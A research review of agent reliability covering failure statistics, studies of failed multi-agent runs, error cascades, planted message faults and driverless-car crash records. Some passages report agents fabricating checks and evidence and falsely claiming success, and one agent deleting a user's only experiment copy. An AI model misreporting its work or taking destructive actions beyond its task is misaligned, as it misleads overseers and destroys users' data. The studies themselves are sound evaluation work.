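Suppose an agent completes *n* test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

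*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

A claim of 99% reliability therefore requires about 300 runs without a failure, and a claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000. If one run fails, the 99.9% claim requires about 4,700. If each task would take a skilled person a day, 3,000 tasks are about 12 years of work, and someone has to write and check them all. The same rule determines how far a self-driving car must travel to show that it is safe.

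Twenty runs without a failure, as in Li and colleagues' test, show only that the failure rate on that task is probably below 14%. A system that fails a task one time in 20 still has a 36% chance of passing all 20 attempts, so Claude Opus 5 would probably eventually fail some of the tasks it completed in all 20 runs.

The rule also assumes that each run gives independent evidence. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, and if all of them succeeded, the rule would put the failure rate below about 2.3%. But if an agent either always completes a task or always fails it, the repeats add no information, and success on all 26 tasks only shows a failure rate below about 11%. Repeats measure how consistently the agent handles the tasks tested, but estimating how it will do on others requires testing more tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*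 (2026) addresses this by tracking uncertainty at the level of attempts, tasks and scenarios.

A change of model or harness weakens the evidence as well, because the clean runs belong to the old version.

### Copies that fail together

A hundred copies of one agent are likely to make more similar mistakes than a hundred clerks would, because the copies share the same model and usually the same harness and instructions. Their failures are therefore far from independent, and a form that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. The copies still don't behave identically. Rabanser and colleagues found that results varied between runs even after they switched off deliberate randomness where they could, partly because of tiny rounding differences on busy servers.

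In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 failed about 34% of all attempts, and those failures were confined to 52% of the tasks. As a rough estimate, then, if one copy has failed a task, a second copy will fail the same task at least 62% of the time. This estimate covers only repeats of identical tasks. The correlation between failures on different tasks is harder to measure and depends on what the tasks have in common.

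Even a weak link matters at scale. Say an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and fails 1% of them. With independent failures, nearly every day brings between 4 and 16, and a day with 30 almost never happens. The standard deviation of the daily count is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)),

where *n* is the number of tasks, *p* is the failure rate and *r* is the correlation between any two tasks on the same day. It is about 3 when *r* is zero and more than 10 when *r* is only 0.01. In the extreme case, the agent makes no mistakes on 99 days and fails all 1,000 tasks on the hundredth, perhaps because a supplier has changed the layout of its invoices. The average failure rate is still 1%.

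An agent like that can easily pass a test. If the company runs 100 trials a day for 30 days, the test has a 74% chance of including no bad day. In that case the company has 3,000 clean runs, and the 3/*n* rule appears to support 99.9% reliability for an agent whose true reliability is 99%. A test has to cover many different conditions to find the bad days, and more runs under the same conditions will not help much.

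A single correction can at least fix every copy of a shared failure. A thousand identical errors are also easier to notice than ten scattered ones, if somebody checks before the agent has processed the whole batch.

### Standards in aviation and process control

Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In process control, which includes chemical plants, the standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. Rabanser and colleagues write that the strictest, SIL 4, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. The standard's usual SIL 4 band for equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shut-off, is slightly looser, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands.

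By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 300,000 demands without a failure to show the lower SIL 4 figure by testing alone. The aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore can't rely on testing whole systems. Instead, they analyse how each part can fail, combine safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, and require flight software to behave deterministically.

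These figures are not directly comparable with an agent's success rate. Aviation limits catastrophic failures most strictly and allows minor ones to happen far more often, while pass^k counts a misspelt name and a deleted database as one failure each. A 1% failure rate may be fine for drafting emails that a person reads before sending, but unacceptable for making payments unattended. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that systems should have to be more reliable as they become more autonomous.

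In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and a fixed range of conditions, all of which are still missing for general-purpose agents. The SIL 4 requirement also applies to a single safety function, not to everything a plant does. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a narrow safeguard, such as a program that blocks payments above a set limit. Engineers can define failure precisely for such a safeguard and test far more cases than they could for the whole agent.

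## Studies of failed runs and of hand-offs between agents

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not where in the run the failure began. An agent may misread the request at the second step and spend the next fifty steps on the wrong problem, or it may make its only mistake when saving the last file. Researchers read the logs of failed runs step by step to tell such cases apart.

### Ninety-five failed runs

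Besides the renamed-account run, Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from public collections. All but seven came from two systems in which several agents work together to answer a question. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of experts and passes the question to them. For each run, the annotation recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against the resulting error, and any response to it.

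In these two systems, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failing result appeared was 67% of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, the most common kind of fault (42%) was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it had never carried out.

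In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure appeared. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent mentioned it but did not change course. No agent acted on the evidence in these 60 runs, which make up 88% of the 68. For instance, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

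An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and in 34 runs an agent responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent tried a different action next but still held the mistaken belief behind the loop, and it was soon stuck again in a slightly different way.

The last result is less bad than it sounds, because the study's design almost guarantees a recovery rate near zero. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and in each they recorded a fault that had led to the failure. If an agent had fully corrected its error, the run would probably have succeeded and stayed out of the sample, or they would have recorded a different fault.

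A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude annotated each run by filling in 38 fields under a written protocol, and no person repeated the work. For 88 of the runs, people had already marked a "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the origin of the failure on that step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin does not necessarily contradict the human label, since a wrong assumption in a plan can come before the step that acts on it. Claude was within one step of the human label in 66% of the labelled CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs. The median CaptainAgent run has only nine steps, and a random guess in a run of that length would be within one step of the label about 31% of the time.

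In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs that people had labelled. The best scores for identifying the exact step were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks, though the models often came within a few steps.

By text search alone, Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 runs in the full Magentic-One collection. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the collection blamed another agent, mostly the web surfer, for 21 of those 25 failures, so anyone who used their labels to improve the system would have worked on the wrong part of it.

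### Early errors and late symptoms

Studies with human labels also place the decisive error early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, with seven models in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never got back on course at step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at step 16.

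In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to commit its work and the folder was not a repository.

This delay helps explain why evidence conflicts on how risk changes during a run. Many decisive errors occur near the start, but the resulting failures become visible later, so the findings depend on whether researchers count the errors or the visible failures.

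Giving a position as a share of the run can mislead, however, because failure itself makes runs longer. Step 7 is 26% of the way through a 27-step run, but it would be 47% if the agent had given up at step 15. Zhao and colleagues found that only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after the point of no return. In 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with invented evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return, so they were mostly a reaction to failure rather than its cause.

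According to Zhao and colleagues, in 58% of the decisive errors the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 33%, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest. The most common specific cause, at 31%, was an unchecked assumption.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs to see what distinguishes failed ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before the point of no return. Ignored evidence, the main theme of Wang and colleagues' study, therefore distinguishes failed runs from successful ones, but the complete absence of recovery in that study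 does not generalize to all agents.

How often agents recover from mistakes seems to depend heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In software engineering the figure was 72%, because failing tests exposed errors that the agents' own reasoning usually missed. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues call these recovery figures directional because they come from smaller samples.

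They also report that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. The medians for early errors either leave out these runs or assign them a starting point anyway. A run can also do damage without failing. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

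### Whether one error leads to the next

Rahman and colleagues found that in software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. They conclude that errors cascade, and the result resembles self-conditioning.

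Differences between runs could produce the same numbers without any cascade. Suppose that 95% of runs have a 1% chance of error at every step, the other 5% have a 45% chance, and errors are independent within each run. Most wrong steps would then come from the error-prone 5%. Across all runs, a step would be wrong about 2% of the time after a correct step and about 32% of the time after a wrong one, a ratio of 14.

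Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used data that largely avoid this problem. In the benchmark Toolathlon, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. In 515 model-task pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Lee defined the usual path for a task as the set of tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being assessed. Lee counted a call to any other tool as a departure from that path.

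After adjusting for each run's own tendency to depart, Lee found that a departure raised the chance of another on the next call by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. This more than doubles the chance, but is far smaller than the factor of 11 to 14 in the other study. The two studies count different things, so Lee's adjustment probably explains only part of the gap. A departure is also not necessarily a mistake, since an agent taking an unusual but valid route may call the same unusual tool five times in a row. The effect was almost as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

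Lee's other main result seems to contradict the studies that found early errors. In the first half of a run, a model's successful and failed attempts at a task kept to the usual path about equally well. A small gap was detectable three quarters of the way through and was larger by the end. Lee concludes that runs usually fail because the agent drifts off course gradually, not because of a single wrong turn near the start.

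A list of tools does not show whether the agent used them correctly. The agent that built its website in the wrong folder ran much the same commands as it would have in the right one. An early false belief can therefore cause a run to fail without changing which tools appear in the log. The late gap may also partly result from failure, since a run that never reaches the final stage of a task never calls the tools for that stage. Lee describes the link between departures and failure as causal, but acknowledges that something else in a run could affect both and that only an experiment would show whether the link is causal.

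### Hard tasks or bad runs

Early errors might also be a sign that the task is hard. If agents tend to make errors at the start of hard tasks and usually fail those tasks, early errors will be correlated with failure even if they do not cause it.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the apparent ability to predict an agent's failures comes from differences in task difficulty. Programs that predict failure from part of a run often score between 0.85 and 0.94 on AUROC, the probability that the program rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Chance is 0.5. Suppose an agent solves one task nine times out of ten and another once in ten. A program that rated every run's risk at its task's failure rate would score 0.90 over ten runs of each task without reading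 any of them, but only 0.5 on the runs of either task alone.

Early warning signs in coding runs mostly identify hard tasks, at least for the predictors tested. In 80,036 runs by three Llama models, a predictor based only on how often a model failed each task scored 0.945. When a predictor based on the start of the run had to separate failed from successful runs of the same model on the same task, it scored 0.54 after five turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, this second predictor's score stayed at about 0.50 throughout.

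This does not rule out early decisive errors. The predictors mainly used features such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions, and a mistaken belief about a folder may not affect any of these. Reading the log itself does not help much either. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run, it recognised at most 29% of the runs that were already past the point of no return, and warned of at most 9% before they reached it. People who label a complete log know how the run ended, so they may call an error decisive when other runs succeed despite the same error.

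Restarting runs avoids this problem of hindsight. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts agents from various points in 47 failed coding runs. The share of continuations that succeed shows the chance of success left at each point. The largest drop in that chance came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, close to the quarter implied by Zhao and colleagues' labels. The task is the same before and after the drop, so its difficulty cannot explain the result. In four runs the chance of success was gone within five steps, and in every run it was gone before the final step.

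The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop, and in a quarter of the runs the gap was 30 steps or more. Zhao and colleagues, working from finished logs, put the median gap at one step. The tasks differ, but a log cannot show whether an agent that did not recover still could have.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

The same limit applies to lessons about prevention. For each of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded which controls would have had access to both the error and the part of the system it affected. Several controls could apply to one run.

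| Control | Share of runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A task contract with goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

Claude judged from the log what each control "would have reached". Nobody reran the agents with any of these controls. A judge with access to the evidence might overlook it, as the agents themselves did, or might stop runs that would have succeeded. The judge's 74% is also close to a restatement of the finding that 72% of the runs contained contrary evidence.

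Claude also judged that restoring an agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Researchers can use logs to find where an error entered and what information was available at the time, but they need new runs to find out what would have prevented the failure.

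### Steps that change something

Most of an agent's steps only read files, search or look up records. In *SABER*, Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these from steps that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking. They used runs from τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Each additional deviation in a step that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the retail tasks. Deviations in other steps had little or no effect.

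These figures refer to odds. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% success rate to about 24%. The figures are given as "up to" because they are the largest among the leading models tested.

This result partly reflects how τ-bench scores runs. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, so a wrong booking fails the task almost by definition, while a wasted search does not affect the score. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, yet the runs failed because the task was to produce an answer, which was wrong or missing. A harmful change can also result from something the agent misread ten steps earlier, so Cuadron Lafuente and colleagues' result identifies the steps at which an error does damage, which may be well after it first arose.

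If only the steps that change something can ruin a task, *n* in *p*^*n* should count only those steps, much as key tokens are counted in Arbuzov and colleagues' model.

### Errors in teams of agents

An error can also enter when one agent passes work to another. In 20% of the CaptainAgent runs in Wang and colleagues' sample, the failure began when the task was first set up. Usually the manager garbled or replaced the task description it gave its experts, so they never received the real question. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, lists poor coordination between agents as one of six main groups of problems.

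The standard vocabulary for such failures is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Its 14 failure modes include disobeying the task specification, failing to ask for clarification, ending too early and verifying incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues report that it is based on 1,600 runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite the same work as finding failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven multi-agent frameworks. Those rates depend on the tasks and models used at the time, so the list of failure modes will probably stay useful longer than the percentages.

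MAST describes symptoms, and one symptom can have many causes. Wang and colleagues found "incorrect verification" in 44 of their runs. The cause was a wrong decision in 16 of these, a fabrication in another 16, a garbled hand-off in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. Making the verifier more careful would not help much if it had been given the wrong question.

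*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Independent teams, in which agents work separately and the system combines their outputs, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. The factor was 4.4 for centralised teams, in which an orchestrator checks the work before combining it.

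These factors describe errors in the logs, not failed tasks. If a single agent fails 10% of its tasks, a team cannot fail 17 times as many, because that would be 170% of the tasks. The agents in an independent team exchange no messages, so errors cannot spread between them. Kim and colleagues attribute the amplification to individual mistakes that reach the final output unchecked.

A central check helped on some tasks but not on others. Centralised teams outperformed a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, where the work divides easily. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, all the teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Communication used up part of the fixed computing budget, and each agent saw only part of the problem. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

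### Planted faults in messages

Logs alone cannot show how much damage a bad hand-off does, because hand-offs tend to go wrong on hard tasks, which may fail anyway. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced faults deliberately in *When Messages Go Wrong*. This is the experiment with more than 29,000 executions in which flat teams kept a 53% success rate and the other teams about 3%. It used 100 tasks from five areas, including online shops, software repairs and the simulated company in which the account was renamed.

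The layouts were simpler than their names suggest:

- In the *sequential* layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The *flat* layout is the same chain with one addition. The worker's evidence also goes straight to the final agent.
- In the *hierarchical* layout, a supervisor instructs one worker and receives the evidence back.

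The flat layout is therefore not a group of equals in discussion. It is a chain with a second route for the evidence, and the planted fault did not touch that route. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment struck the hand-off that this route bypasses. When the fault struck earlier, the flat layout's advantage was less than one percentage point. The following success rates are for DeepSeek V4 Flash on website administration, when one message never arrived:

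| Layout | Lost request to the worker | Lost observation | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The 53% average thus depends on the mix of faults. More generally, a run usually survives if the missing information can still arrive by another route. In the sequential and hierarchical layouts, 110 of the DeepSeek runs in this comparison lost an observation while the agents were still browsing. In 82 of these runs, the agents later received another table from the site, and 74 succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. Switching the model did little to make up for a missing route. In matched cases, it rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27%.

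Incomplete messages are more likely than missing ones to go unnoticed. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by a partial message produced no immediate warning, compared with 26% of those caused by altered content and none of those caused by evidence that never arrived. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence did not support the answer. Some of their failure rates are therefore higher than an ordinary benchmark would give.

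In an older experiment, a team with a leader did better than a team of equals. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested teams of four GPT-3.5 agents on mathematics problems. A team in which one leader coordinated three workers scored 36 without faults, and 30 and 28 under two kinds of planted fault. A team in which all four agents exchanged answers with one another scored 28 without faults, and 20 and 16 under the same two kinds. The leader could compare three workers' answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor had only one worker and no other source of evidence.

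The team's score also depended on which agents were faulty. In another of that paper's tests, the team scored 16 when only the solver was faulty, 14 when the solver and critic were faulty, and 2 when the solver and planner were faulty.

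## Records and incidents from deployed systems

Driverless cars have been making long chains of decisions on public roads for years, and companies in the United States have to report the cars' crashes to the federal government. These records are much longer than any benchmark, but interpreting them takes some care.

### Miles needed to show safety

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. At the time, the American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would require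 about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before self-driving cars go on sale. Far fewer miles are needed when the events being counted are more common and the difference between human drivers and the fleet is larger. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a fleet has one, ten million miles are more than enough to show that the fleet does better.

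The calculation also assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. A reliability researcher makes this objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the researcher asks how much the driving adds to what they could already claim. Strong claims remain hard to prove even with this earlier evidence, because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. End-to-end systems have less earlier evidence to build on if, as Sifakis holds, testing is the only practical way to check a neural network.

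### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes between its own crashes and the crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
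| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not establish how Waymo's fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three fatalities over that distance.

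The human figures come from police reports and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it may understate its advantage on those measures.

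Crash rate comparisons also depend on the unit. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet that counts its own crashed vehicles has to be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make it look about 70% more dangerous than it is.

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The result supports a claim about replacing average driving in the cities studied, but it does not show that the system is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo also cannot yet adjust the comparison for the time of day.

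An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes from federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

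The size of the reduction depends heavily on which crashes the researchers considered reportable. If they had kept twice as many of Waymo's, the reduction would have been 37% instead of 68%. But many people fail to report crashes that they should, which lowers the recorded human rate and makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's own page reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The IIHS and Waymo comparisons cover different periods and kinds of crash, but their results for injury crashes across all cities are close, with IIHS finding 81% fewer per mile. Waymo's advantage therefore seems to be larger for injuries than for minor vehicle damage.

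These rates are remarkable for such a long chain of decisions. Waymo has one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles. If a car adjusts its controls ten times a second and averages 25 miles per hour, it makes about two billion adjustments over that distance. There is no evidence that every adjustment is right. Driving has a high recovery rate because a car that is slightly too far to the left can correct its position a moment later, and it corrects most errors before they do harm.

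### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is an end-to-end system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, describes a neural network that learns by imitating good human driving. Tesla asks for exemptions from existing rules, partly because regulations written for rule-based systems do not fit a driving path produced by "continuous probabilistic optimization". A driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times.

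North American owners drove about 1.9 billion miles in 2025 with Full Self-Driving on Tesla's newer hardware. Cars using it had 40% fewer major collisions per mile on local streets and 69% fewer on arterial roads than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

Those figures describe the software and its driver together. Owners decide when to switch FSD on, and they can take over when it is about to make a mistake. Highways make up 63% of FSD miles but 46% of manually driven miles. Tesla compares the two on similar types of road, but acknowledges that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If people tend to switch FSD off in heavy rain, crashes in heavy rain will count against manual driving.

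Tesla also reports more than 793,000 miles of supervised testing in Europe without a collision caused by FSD. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the rate below about 3.8 per million miles, which is roughly IIHS's figure for human drivers, so the tests cannot show that FSD's rate is lower. On fixed routes through six European cities, FSD passed 99.2% of its intersection tests, and none of the failures was critical to safety. If failures are independent, a drive through 50 intersections has about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure.

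Tesla's executives have claimed that FSD is ten times safer than a human driver. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag opened with crashes nationwide in which a vehicle was towed. Many towed-vehicle crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. When a former federal statistician compared Tesla's airbag crashes with airbag crashes nationwide, the factor fell from ten to about three.

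Even the factor of three probably makes FSD look safer than it is. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety features. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the company's report "marketing puffery".

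### Federal investigations of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating certain kinds of driving decisions by FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In the most common incidents, a car ran a red light or entered an oncoming lane. Some cars apparently stopped at the light and then drove on while it was still red.

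Several of these incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a consistent mistake. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem there. It is hard to tell whether the system makes the same mistake at similar intersections, because its network has no inspectable rule about red lights.

NHTSA also wants to know whether drivers had time to step in. According to some complaints, the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. A sudden move into an oncoming lane may leave the driver almost no time to react. In December 2025, NHTSA demanded more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

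Another investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes in glare, fog or other poor visibility, one of them fatal. Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. In other similar crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

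FSD's decision to keep driving depended on its cameras being able to see the road. A check was meant to detect when they couldn't, but it apparently failed in the same conditions as the driving system. A radar's failures might have been independent of the cameras' failures. Tesla judged that a later update to the check might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026, and E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports that it covers more than three million cars.

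### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with human monitors in the cars and others working remotely. By January 2026 the taxis had been in 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) concluded that human drivers were four times safer by Tesla's own measure. *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (CBS News) reports that two of the crashes caused minor injuries and the five most recent caused only property damage.

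Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million miles. IIHS's rate for human drivers is 4.06, but it includes only crashes that people would normally report to the police, which were 22% of the crashes driverless-car companies reported. Applying that share to Tesla gives just under four per million, about the same as human drivers. The true figure may be higher, because a 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents from the federal reports and because the monitors may have prevented some crashes. Any estimate based on only 14 crashes is very rough.

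Good results from short records need the same caution. In July 2026 Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At IIHS's rate, human drivers would average about 1.5 police-reportable crashes over that distance, and would have none about 21% of the time. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers notable.

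On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened a review of how the company had certified that the car meets federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months. The four in driverless taxi service happened at about 8 kilometres per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

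NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed past schools. The petition links to three videos and involves no crash. NHTSA opened it in October to decide whether to investigate the allegation.

### Comparing the designs

These records cannot establish that modular design is better than end-to-end learning, because the systems also differ in other ways. Waymo's cars drive without a human driver in chosen areas that the company has mapped in detail, and they have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as cameras. FSD relies on cameras and drives almost anywhere, with a person who chooses when to use it and can correct it.

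Waymo's and Tesla's architectures are more alike than the contrast between them suggests. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its driving model end to end but keeps structured intermediate outputs and uses a separate layer to check each planned path. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that staff had spent months filming and labelling the Austin service area before the launch. One said the company had trained the car for a restricted zone, where "you can't get creative". If these accounts are accurate, Tesla's record in Austin is weak evidence of how its system would drive in a city without that preparation.

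Any of these differences could explain a gap in crash rates. The laboratory experiments on learned driving could vary the training method while holding the road constant, but no public crash record allows that comparison. A company would have to run both designs on the same streets with the same sensors and supervision to isolate the effect of the architecture.

### Software agents at work

Software agents have no equivalent of a vehicle's odometer or a police crash report, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys and from the companies that supply the models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed people who build agents and received 306 valid responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or in a pilot phase. It also studied 20 systems in depth. It found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and that 74% relied mainly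 on human evaluation.

The companies seem to have dealt with compounding errors largely by keeping the chains short. A good record therefore reflects the people around the system as well as the model, and is weak evidence of how the system would perform over a hundred steps.

Pan and colleagues found respondents through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, all of which attract enthusiasts, so the sample was not random. They stopped collecting responses in October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

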